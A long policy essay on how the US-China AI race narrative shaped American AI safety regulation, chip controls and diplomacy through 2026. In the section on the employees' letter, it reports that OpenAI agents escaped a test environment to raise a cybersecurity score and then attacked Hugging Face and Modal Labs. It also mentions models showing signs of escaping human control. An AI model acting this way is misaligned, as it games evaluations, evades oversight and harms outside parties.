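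*The State of State AI Law* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2025) reports that the Senate removed the section by 99 votes to 1. Hundreds of state leaders, including Republicans, had objected. Senators who were ready to restrict chip sales because of China did not accept China as a reason to override their own states. President Trump tried again in December with an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws.

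There is a serious argument for preemption, which means replacing state laws with a federal one. In *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*, Thierer told Congress that conflicting state rules make it harder to share data and acquire users, and that a national framework would help the country build the computing capacity it needs against China. AI services tend to improve as more people use them, so conflicting rules can do more harm than any single rule. But the New York State Senate's *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off* answers that opponents of state rules haven't estimated what the rules cost, and that the proposed alternative was almost no lasting federal law. It adds that China regulates AI more at the national level than the United States does and has been catching up anyway.

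Roll Call's *Winning the AI arms race holds appeal for both parties* (2026) quotes Joe Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, who accepts that the competition is real but says that people use the story of a race "to unlock" policies such as preemption, which should be judged on their own merits. The Heritage Foundation's *You Don’t Beat China by Letting Big Tech Run Wild* takes a similar view from the right. It argues that having less AI oversight won't win the race for China, but that China could win if nobody uses American technology, and that people need a reason to trust that technology. Heritage therefore wants federal standards before any preemption. Its campaigning arm, Heritage Action, backed the chip bills of 2026, so at least one hawkish organization supports both chip controls and some domestic rules, though not necessarily the rules that safety advocates want.

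Leading the Future brought the argument into elections. It is a super PAC, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. It started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others, and promised to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority." *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes its aim as blocking state AI rules and punishing lawmakers who push them.

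The super PAC Leading the Future was struggling by October 2026. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) found that it had reported no new donations in the previous quarter. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) counts $72.3 million in spending by AI-focused super PACs up to November 6, with $27.9 million from the industry side and $44.4 million from funds that favor safety rules or oppose the power of AI companies. In an exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. Many were probably thinking of electricity bills, since the industry lost 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centers. But these figures don't suggest that the argument about a race with China has made American voters unwilling to regulate AI.

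### The renamed institutes

The British and American governments both set up AI safety institutes after the Bletchley summit of 2023, and both dropped the word "safety" from their names in 2025. In February the British institute became the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would focus on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or free speech. In June the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The new center would test American models under voluntary agreements and also examine foreign models, with DeepSeek's among the first.

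These similar changes meant different things in Britain and the United States. The British institute continued to study loss of control and soon started a £15 million fund for alignment research. For its staff, "security" was a narrower label that still covered catastrophic risks and may have protected their budget. The renamed American center gave priority to standards that would help American companies, and its security work focused largely on China. The loss of oversight was small, because the old institute could not compel companies to do anything either. Safety advocates did not ask for either change, though people who had spent years describing AI as a security problem had little basis for objecting to the British one.

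In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Khlaaf and Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which is critical of the technology industry, accuse AI labs and "AI safety" organizations of "safety revisionism". They mean that these groups take terms from safety engineering, such as "safety case" and "red-teaming", and give them looser meanings that make it easier to put AI into weapons and critical infrastructure.

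Khlaaf and Myers West contrast this with the work of Chauncey Starr, an engineer who helped build the first atomic bombs and later founded the field of risk analysis. Starr proposed that nuclear power should never expose people to a risk of more than about one death a year per 10,000 people, roughly the level they accept in daily life, and should aim for one per 100 million. Elected bodies would decide how much risk to accept, and engineers would only measure it. Khlaaf and Myers West say AI developers now do both and cite the race with China and the danger of extinction as reasons to hurry. Starr set these thresholds during a real arms race, so rivalry alone is no reason to drop them.

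That is a good point about military systems with a defined job, such as picking targets, where testers can count errors. It is harder to apply to the loss of human control, because there is no record of past failures from which to calculate a rate. The paper also treats safety organizations as if they agreed, but Barnett's institute wants to stop large training runs and has no interest in faster military adoption. The paper's case rests on definitions and public statements, which can show that terms are now used more loosely but not that a defense agency accepted a dangerous system as a result.

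### Is China in the race?

The most detailed research on the race story is *When the Chips Are Down*, an April 2026 paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, Shakeel Hashim of Transformer and two co-authors. It traces who told the story and what they wanted from it, using newspaper advertisements, testimony, white papers, submissions to government, and the jobs and investments that connect companies with officials.

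One account attributes the story of an AI race with China to two groups. Under Biden, the story came largely from people who expected AGI soon, including Schmidt, Amodei, CSET and the think tank RAND, and it supported chip controls. Under Trump, it came largely from investors and executives close to Andreessen Horowitz, Scale AI and Peter Thiel, and it supported deregulation and exports. Some of those promoting the story profited directly. Scale AI won a $249 million Pentagon contract in 2022, and the day after Trump's inauguration its head, Wang, ran a full-page advertisement saying that America "Must Win the AI War."

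This method is good at showing who used the argument and who stood to gain, but it can't measure what difference the argument made, because most of these people had several ways of getting what they wanted. The research also comes from inside the AI safety world. As the article discloses, Transformer's main funder is Open Philanthropy, under its new name. Open Philanthropy also funded CSET and RAND, so it has paid both for some of the people who built the race narrative and for a critique of it.

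The authors' most important claim is that China's government is not racing to AGI. Its AI+ Initiative, the main plan for using AI across the economy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan released in March 2026 says only that the country will "explore development paths" for general AI. Beijing has not gathered the country's computing power into one project, as a serious attempt would require. In The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke add that most of China's influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is imminent. They also list steps on safety, such as an action plan for global governance and the February 2025 launch of a Chinese counterpart to the AI safety institutes. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* likewise describes narrower Chinese investments aimed at manufacturing and consumer products.

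In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues still found that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence." China could have a secret project, but large computing clusters are hard to hide. Some Chinese executives, including DeepSeek's founder, do want AGI.

Critics of the race story should take more seriously the possibility that China's restraint is partly a result of the chip controls. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that betting everything on computing power makes little sense for Chinese labs because they have fewer advanced chips and less money. Defenders of the controls could say they prevented a race, though critics could reply that there was never going to be one. The 2017 plan gives the critics some support, since Chinese planners already treated AI as a tool for growth before the controls existed, but it doesn't show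 what Beijing would have done after ChatGPT with unlimited Nvidia chips.

### Would safety rules lose the race?

Gilad Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, accepts for the sake of argument that the United States should care about winning the race with China, and asks whether deregulation would help. The case for what Abiri calls the Regulation Sacrifice, giving up safety rules in order to win, assumes that extra speed produces a lasting lead, that safety rules slow companies down substantially, and that a country that races without safeguards ends up more secure.

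Abiri rejects all three. The measured gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months, so any lead gained through deregulation would soon disappear. Clear rules can help companies by reducing uncertainty. A country without safeguards becomes easier to attack with AI, whether through hacking, propaganda or engineered diseases, so both superpowers become less safe if they deregulate.

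The first argument is weaker than it seems. A 2% gap in test scores can still mean a lead of months, and Chhabra's estimate of a six-to-nine-month lead dates from well after the gap had narrowed. The argument also undermines the lead-time case for chip controls, because a lead that disappears within months can't provide time for years of safety work. For the second argument, Abiri relies heavily on studies that found environmental rules had small effects on competitiveness. But rules on car exhaust didn't make manufacturers wait before using one year's model to design the next, as AI safety rules could.

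Scott Alexander, a blogger widely read by AI safety advocates, argued in his 2025 Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* that the American lead is so big that the cost of safety rules wouldn't threaten it. He looked at the bills under discussion, such as California's SB 53, which required the largest developers to publish safety policies, test for catastrophic misuse and protect whistleblowers.

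Two nonprofits, METR and Apollo Research, were already running such tests on budgets that he put at $5 million and $15 million a year. He allowed $25 million for a company to do the same and guessed that training GPT-6 would cost $25 billion to $75 billion, so the tests would add at most 0.1% to the cost. People at AI labs told him that delay and complexity mattered more than the tests themselves and suggested 1%. He added another 1% for the next round of demands, which he expected to be outside audits and location checks on chips. If the United States could train a model ten times as large as China's best, a 2% increase in costs would reduce that to about 9.8 times as large (10 ÷ 1.02).

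Alexander also estimated that a tenfold advantage in compute was worth one to two years. On that assumption, we can convert his other figures into time by working out what fraction of a tenfold change each one represents.

| Change | American advantage in compute | Lead lost |
|---|---|---|
| Safety rules add 2% to training costs | From 10 times to 9.8 | 3 to 6 days |
| Ten rules each add 10% | From 10 times to 3.9 | 5 to 10 months |
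| Chip smuggling continues at its usual rate | From 31 times to 10 | 6 to 12 months |
| Washington lets China buy advanced chips | From 30 times to 1.7 | 15 to 30 months |

The last two rows use projections from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, of how much computing power each country would add in 2026, so they are only roughly comparable with the first two. The gap between a few days and a year or more is still large enough to support Alexander's main complaint. Some of the loudest opponents of safety rules, including David Sacks, also wanted to sell chips to China. Alexander concluded that they had not arrived at these two positions by thinking carefully about the race.

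Some safety rules might help the United States. SB 53, which became law in September 2025, makes developers disclose how they protect model weights, and better protection helps keep out Chinese spies. Location checks on chips would make smuggling harder. A small rule now might also prevent a much harsher one after an accident.

The training cost is the weakest part of the arithmetic. If a training run costs $2.5 billion instead of $25 billion, the same $25 million of tests adds 1% to the cost, and the labs' tenfold adjustment for delay raises that to 10%. That would still shorten the lead by only two to four weeks.

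Safety advocates' demands have changed more than the cost of testing has. Alexander's cost estimate covered disclosure and tests, but not the waiting periods that Amodei proposed in November 2026. Lifland expects those to cause a two-month delay, roughly a quarter of the lead that Chhabra estimated. That is too large to dismiss, so supporters of such a law have to argue that its benefits justify the delay. Alexander foresaw a time when rules might be strong enough to slow American AI substantially, but he expected it in the 2030s.

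His charge of inconsistency does not apply to hawks who oppose both chip sales and safety rules. He also distinguished safety rules from laws such as Colorado's, which requires schools, hospitals and employers that use AI to check it for discrimination. He thought such laws could slow the spread of AI, which is where China hopes to win, so he agreed with Thierer about some state laws.

Abiri thinks American leads are too short to be worth chasing, while Alexander thinks the lead is too long for safety rules to threaten. The Regulation Sacrifice makes most sense in a situation between these two, where the lead is short but whoever holds it at the right moment wins permanently, so a few weeks could decide the outcome. This idea of a decisive strategic advantage came from people worried about AI risk.

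### What the advocates added

Companies would have used China as an argument against regulation even if safety advocates had never mentioned it. Zuckerberg testified more than a year before CSET published its first chip paper. "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done," Samm Sacks says of Washington, and this was true of many subjects besides AI. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, a review of the literature, also attributes the narrative largely to state officials and policy pundits who see AI as a key to national security.

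Safety advocates might still have lent expert credibility to warnings about China. A senator may discount such a warning from Meta but listen to a researcher with no products to sell. This probably happened with chip controls, since CSET's alumni wrote much of the plan. There is less reason to think it happened with deregulation. The campaigns against SB 1047 and the state laws came from investors and companies that were fighting the safety advocates and had their own executives and lobby groups.

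AI safety advocates may have added the idea of a decisive strategic advantage to the argument about racing China. Zuckerberg warned in 2018 about falling behind in a market. By 2025, according to Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke, groups funded by technology companies were warning of Chinese superintelligence. The threat of a permanent loss can justify much more than the threat of losing market share.

Suppose a safety rule lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe from 5% to 4% and the chance that America stays ahead from 80% to 79.5%. The rule is worth having unless a Chinese victory would be more than twice as bad as the catastrophe. That is absurd if a Chinese victory means lost sales, but some people will believe it if victory means permanent domination by a dictatorship. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how the prospect of permanent domination can make even a small delay seem too harmful.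 Anyone who expects superintelligence to be that powerful should also expect the catastrophe to be enormous, so the argument doesn't settle the matter.

But the officials who did most to deregulate AI didn't rely on the idea of a decisive strategic advantage. Krishnan called the notion of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong", and Sacks defined winning as having the world use American technology. President Trump's slogan of September 2026, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", could refer to such an advantage, but it would fit a trade war equally well. So the safety advocates' idea may have made the China argument more dramatic, especially in calls for a Manhattan Project, without being needed for it to succeed against regulation.

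Advocates who cite rivalry with China have not abandoned domestic rules either. The Center for AI Safety's political arm sponsored SB 1047, and Hendrycks co-wrote a national-security strategy a few months after the veto. Anthropic gave the final version of SB 1047 qualified support, opposed the ten-year ban on state laws and endorsed SB 53, while asking for tighter chip controls throughout. This is evidence against the simplest version of the displacement objection, that advocates who start talking about China lose interest in safety at home. It doesn't rule out a subtler version, that their audience pays attention only to what they say about China.

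### Experiments on framing

Only an experiment could separate the effect of a message from what its audience already believed, and the closest one predates ChatGPT. *In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes an experiment from late 2021, in which the researchers worked with an AI think tank to send emails to about 7,300 American state legislators. They randomly assigned each legislator to one of six versions, which contained a story, expert information or only basic facts about the think tank, and emphasized either technological competition or ethics. One story was about growing competition with China, and another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition error. The researchers recorded who clicked on the links or signed up for a webinar.

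Legislators who got a story were 30% more likely to engage than those who got only the basic facts. Expert information worked about as well as stories. Emails about competition did no better than emails about ethics in either party.

That result slightly weakens the prediction, drawn earlier from securitization theory, that a threat from an enemy persuades better than one without an enemy. It also weakens the claim that advocates had to talk about China to be heard. But the researchers measured whether legislators opened a link, and people can click on a story about China without wanting to act on it. The ethical story was about a wrongful arrest, which is much easier to picture than a loss of control over AI. State legislators also do not run foreign policy, so members of Congress might respond more strongly to China.

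The public seems to favor AI safety even without hearing the argument about China. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a conjoint experiment in seven countries, in which people chose between proposals whose features varied at random. On average, respondents preferred safety to innovation, government authority to private authority, and international rules to national ones. The preference for international rules was strongest for military AI, where people concerned mainly with national rivalry might be expected to oppose them. Support for regulating AI was highest in China, Britain and the United States. But the experiment did not vary whether respondents read about a Chinese threat, so it can't show how well these preferences hold up when they do.

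A simple experiment could test displacement directly. Researchers would give one group the national-security case for chip controls, a second group the safety rationale, a third group both and a fourth group neither, then ask everyone about chip controls and mandatory testing of American models. People who read only the national-security case should support testing less than those who read nothing if displacement is real, and more if concern carries over from one subject to the other. The third group would show whether an advocate can make both arguments at once without the first weakening the second.

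Reliably detecting a difference of five percentage points would take about 1,600 people in each group. That is affordable for a survey of the public. A survey of state legislators could just about reach that size if nearly all of them answered, but they never do. Congress, with 535 members, is too small.

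## Arguments for limits that do not treat China as the threat

Safety advocates have also called for limits on AI without presenting China as the threat, and these appeals offer the closest comparison with the chip campaigns. The Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction risk in May 2023. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Barnett works, published a draft treaty in November 2025 that would cap training compute worldwide. In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), and in September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026) and 19 other groups wrote to the Senate.

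| Appeal | What needs protection | Audience | Request | Result by December 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 statement | Humanity | Governments and the public | Make the risk of extinction a global priority | Summits, safety institutes and voluntary testing |
| Draft treaty | Humanity | Governments, above all in Washington and Beijing | Ban training runs above a fixed size | No government has adopted it |
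| *Pacing the Frontier* | Society's ability to understand and control AI | The US government | Support international work on tools for slowing AI | Backing from company leaders, refusal from President Trump |
| Letter to the Senate | Humanity and "American communities" | The Senate | Binding standards, compulsory audits and room for state laws | No law, but a voluntary accord at the White House two weeks later |

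### A sentence and a treaty

The 2023 statement is 22 words long. Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and several Chinese scientists could all sign it because it committed nobody to anything. They named a threat to humanity's survival, which is how a macrosecuritization begins, but they did not ask for an exceptional measure.

Governments gave the signatories of the May 2023 statement on AI risk roughly what they had asked for. The Bletchley summit followed that November. Triolo writes in The Cairo Review that over the next 18 months, a network of government safety institutes formed and established links with the leading labs for testing models. It is hard to tell how much the statement contributed, because ChatGPT had already made ministers nervous about AI. Two months before the statement, the Future of Life Institute had published an open letter with a more specific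 request, a six-month pause, but no lab paused.

The draft treaty would ban any training run that uses more than 10^24 operations, and any further training of a finished model that uses more than 10^23. The Texas run of 5×10^26 operations would be 500 times over the first limit, and so would the same run in Shanghai. The threshold for reporting a run under Biden's executive order was 100 times higher than that limit. Governments would also require owners of more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, to keep them in monitored facilities.

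These two limits depend on each other. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second, so 16 of them doing useful work 40% of the time would take about five years to reach the cap of 10^24 operations (10^24 ÷ (16 × 10^15 × 0.4) seconds). Someone with one cluster just under the registration limit could not do much harm with it, but a hundred such clusters linked over the internet could in theory reach the cap in under three weeks. Inspectors would therefore also need to know where chips go when they leave the factory.

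The harder problem is that better algorithms weaken a fixed cap, just as they weaken chip controls. At Barnett's slow rate, 10^24 operations would achieve four years from now what takes about 8×10^25 today. The drafters therefore also want to ban some research, and a government that polices which algorithms people may study is claiming extensive "special rights", in Wæver's term. They imagine the United States and China leading the coalition together, but concede that the political will for it does not exist.

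### The letter from inside the companies

*Pacing the Frontier* asked for much less. It said that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun "our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". It asked for help building the tools to slow down if that ever becomes necessary (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), but did not ask anyone to slow down.

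Foreign countries appear in the statement only as competitors that, like companies, are under pressure not to slow down alone. Aschenbrenner treated that pressure as a reason for America to get further ahead, while the employees saw it as the problem to solve.

Leaving China out also allowed people who disagree about chip controls to sign. Anthropic would soon leave OpenAI's trade association over the chip bills, but the chief scientists of both companies signed. Amodei signed too, though Willison (2026) records that shortly before, he had repeated his warning about authoritarian governments having better models than America's. One Anthropic employee added a personal comment about "the liberties of the free world". Some signatories still accepted the national-security case, but the sentence they signed didn't depend on it.

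The letter probably drew attention more because of events than because of its wording. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Anthropic disclosed on April 7 that its Mythos model had taught itself to exploit security flaws nobody had noticed for nearly two decades. On June 4 it became the first frontier lab to call for a coordinated way to pause. On July 21 OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Its agents had escaped a test environment to get a better score on a cybersecurity test, then attacked both Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The letter appeared a week later and had 1,324 signatures by August 2. A caption in ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) presented the letter as a reaction to the OpenAI incident.

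That may get the order of events slightly wrong. Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape the petition's language, which suggests that people were drafting it before the public heard of the breach. The petition is also about automated research and never mentions hacking. But Altman called the breach the first he had felt "viscerally" and said it forced OpenAI to pause training. In 2023 he had signed a much blunter one-sentence warning about extinction without pausing anything.

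### Twenty groups write to the Senate

In its September 16 letter to Senate leaders, the coalition said openly that the summer's "multi-agent AI incidents" and whistleblower accounts required a strong response, and that advanced AI poses "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity". It wanted enforceable standards set by the government instead of the companies, independent audits that companies could not refuse, and a federal law that would let states go further.

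The letter does not mention China. It mentions national security once, alongside the future of American communities, but describes the threat as coming from American companies that had "broken the public trust". The signatories were a mixed group that included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen, the Future of Life Institute and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. Girish Sastry, who led the 2024 paper on governing compute, signed as an individual. Humans First made the same argument from the right.

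Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Alliance for Secure AI worked on the chip bills in the same months and before the same Congress as the push for safety standards, so the two efforts can be compared. By December 5, the defense package included three chip bills, and the Commerce Department had issued a binding rule on remote access. No binding safety standards had been attached to any bill or rule. This fits the prediction that warnings about enemies persuade better than warnings about accidents, especially since 2026 had a dramatic example of each, a suspected Chinese spy and a swarm of runaway agents.

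The comparison is imperfect, though, because the chip bills had hawkish sponsors and, in most cases, a head start. Their costs also fall mainly on Nvidia, some toolmakers and foreign buyers, while safety standards would bind every leading American lab. A senator with no view about foreign enemies or AI accidents might still find a chip bill easier to vote for.

The government also restricted an American lab in one case. In June it applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and forced the company to withdraw them from public access. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, calls the step unprecedented. The concern began with Mythos's hacking ability, which would be dangerous in anyone's hands. An export control can affect Americans in this way, presumably because a model open to the public is also open to foreigners. Export controls are therefore more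 useful at home than the chip rules suggest, although this one stopped a release and would not have stopped the training run.

### The White House accord

On September 29 President Trump and six companies, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. The single-page accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). It is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump called it "morally binding", Amodei called it "a start", and David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility".

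Safety risk seems to explain why there was an accord. Basu presents it as Washington's response to the most alarming run of safety failures so far, and nothing that happened in China that month would have been a reason to put auditors at Google. Rivalry with China does more to explain why the accord is so light. Three days before the signing, Trump told reporters that America "is not going to be putting on brakes", and that people who wanted brakes were trying to stop its progress "because we're leading China by a lot", according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026).

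He also compared fears about AI to global warming, which he considers a hoax. A president with that view might have preferred self-policing even if China had no AI industry, so his stated reason, rivalry with China, may not have been his main one.

Unlike any chip measure, the accord applies in Texas. xAI signed it, so an auditor should at least look at the controls around its next run on the scale of Grok 4. Reuters reported on December 3 that the six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. The accord does not limit the size of a run. The advocates who had asked the Senate for compulsory audits got voluntary ones, along with a vague mention of future "laws or regulations".

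### Did chip controls block a safety regime?

Triolo made the boldest claim about the harm done by treating China as the threat. He wrote in 2025 that American policy "has blocked" progress toward an international regime of AI safety and "will continue to preclude" it, because no guardrails can work globally without China. The need to include China is hard to dispute. If Chinese labs are near the frontier, a cap that leaves them out would not limit frontier AI worldwide.

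The timing of events weakens the first point. China signed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023, a year after the first sweeping chip controls and about two weeks after the United States had tightened them. Much of the progress that Triolo himself praises came after that. He was also present in Paris in February 2025 when China presented its own network of AI safety organizations. In the summer of 2026 the United Nations held the first session of its Global Dialogue on AI Governance for all 193 member states, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). None of these meetings produced binding limits, but "blocked" would be fair only if a binding regime had been on offer, and none was.

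Triolo is more convincing on escalation. By May 2025 China had responded to American controls by banning exports of critical minerals and rare earths, and he worries about worse. If Beijing came to believe that American companies were about to reach AGI with chips made in Taiwan, it might move against the island when it otherwise would not. The danger comes from the belief that whoever reaches AGI first wins everything, and chip controls add to the danger by leaving only one side with access to Taiwan's factories.

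The Chinese participant's complaint to Samm Sacks about the US Action Plan points to a different mechanism. It is plausible, since safety advocates in Beijing have to answer colleagues who ask why China should restrain itself while America races ahead. But the administration that issued the plan was loosening limits on chip sales to China, so the complaint is better evidence against talk of an AI race in general than against the safety advocates who argued for chip controls.

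Later evidence from China points the other way. In November 2026 Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay on the challenges of global AI governance, with a warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in so authoritative a Chinese outlet. American talk of dominance may have silenced such concerns in the summer of 2025, but they were being voiced again 16 months later. The incidents at American labs presumably contributed, as they had in Washington.

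### The cost to American advocates of cooperation

In the United States, the race framing has worked against people who want to talk to China. At a Capitol Hill panel with two Chinese scientists in the spring of 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders called for more international cooperation on AI rules. Transformer reported that conservatives accused him of "schmoozing with top Chinese AI governance officials." The head of the American Edge Project said that Chinese propaganda was trying to turn Americans against data centers, and that lawmakers such as Sanders were "walking right into it." Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard.

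Sanders is hard to embarrass, so the attacks probably did him little harm. A senator from a more competitive state, or a young researcher who hopes for a government job, might have decided to avoid panels with Chinese scientists. People who stay away leave no record, so this effect is easy to underestimate and impossible to measure from press coverage.

But Bessent himself was soon negotiating with China. After Trump visited Beijing in May, Bessent said the two countries would "set up a protocol" to keep powerful models away from nonstate actors, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026). By July he was due to lead the American delegation, and Beijing was asking for technical rather than political talks, Quartz (2026) reported. His subject was the risk of terrorists or criminals using a stolen model, which Hendrycks and colleagues had also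 identified as the most likely area for cooperation with China. An official who believes the US is in an AI race with China can negotiate about that risk without conceding anything in the race.

### What the two governments agreed

Beijing was quicker than Washington to publicize the May result. The Chinese foreign ministry announced an AI dialogue between the two governments (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). U.S. officials had issued no similar statement when CSIS published *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. People's Daily described AI as a "new frontier" for cooperation (Tian, *World does not want 'AI Iron Curtain', China's Communist Party mouthpiece says*, 2026).

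At the September summit in Washington, the US and Chinese governments agreed to a follow-up exchange in November, in addition to the hotline for AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs at the summit, though analysts valued its working groups. Sarah Kreps of Cornell told ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that both sides want to avoid a catastrophe but have also praised AI as a means of competing, which makes bold joint action very difficult.

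Chip controls, then, don't prevent talks. They and the national-security case for them might still prevent an agreement that would satisfy Barnett, but in late 2026 the more obvious obstacle was Trump's reluctance to cooperate. On the day the two governments announced the hotline, he said he would "rather not integrate" American and Chinese efforts, explaining, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported the same position a week later. At talks in Shenzhen in November, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

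Trump's remark is awkward for Anthropic, which defends chip denial on the grounds that a large lead gives American labs room to slow down and gives Washington leverage to bring Beijing into negotiations. Trump believed the United States had a large lead, and he gave that as his reason for neither slowing down nor negotiating. Another president might reason differently, and the lead that Trump calls large may be only the six to nine months that Chhabra estimates. Still, his response is the only test so far of how a government behaves when it thinks it is well ahead.

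Xi's words also deserve some suspicion. A country that is behind has the most to gain from a general slowdown, as the Soviet Union did from American disarmament in 1946, and calling for human control requires nothing of it until someone proposes inspections. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* judges that in an earlier round of AI talks Beijing was largely trying to steady the wider relationship, while Washington treated the talks as a matter of national security and technology governance. The Qiushi essay is better evidence of real concern, because the Party wrote it for its own officials.

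### Something to bargain with

Some supporters of chip controls think the controls make an agreement with China more likely, because Beijing wants chips and Washington can offer them. Khan made this argument in 2021, and Salib's proposal to bargain over "throttling" is a tougher version. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is an encouraging precedent, because states without the bomb promised not to build one in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. In the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren't Working* (2026), the journalist Sebastian Mallaby suggested the treaty as a possible model for AI in two or three years' time. His guest, Chris McGuire, had negotiated with Russia on nuclear arms before he worked on the 2022 controls.

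The bargain works only if the other side knows what it must do to get the goods. The ozone treaty made this clear, because any country could escape its trade restrictions by joining. No American chip rule contains such a condition. Even if China adopted the strictest training cap in the world, its companies would still face a presumption of denial for the best chips.

The offer also has to be attractive. Nvidia said that its licenses to sell the H200 in China had not generated much interest, and sales there brought in under 1% of its data center revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). An older chip that Beijing doesn't much want wins few concessions. Newer chips and chipmaking machines would win more, but the hawks are least willing to give those up. McGuire raised another possible source of leverage. Washington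 could cut off Chinese companies that train on American clouds, whereas a halt to chip exports takes years to have an effect. The November rule on remote access may weaken this leverage by reducing how much Chinese companies rent from American providers.

So far nobody has tried to trade chip access for safety commitments. The US trade representative said that chip controls did not come up at the May summit. In September Senate Democrats attacked Trump for loosening the controls at all. Chuck Schumer called him the first president to have "negotiated away our export controls," and Elizabeth Warren wanted Congress to set the policy by law so that it could not be changed in talks with Beijing. The AI OVERWATCH Act would do that for Blackwell chips. If it passes, a president who wanted to offer Blackwell chips in exchange for a verified cap on training would have to wait at least 18 months or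 ask Congress first.
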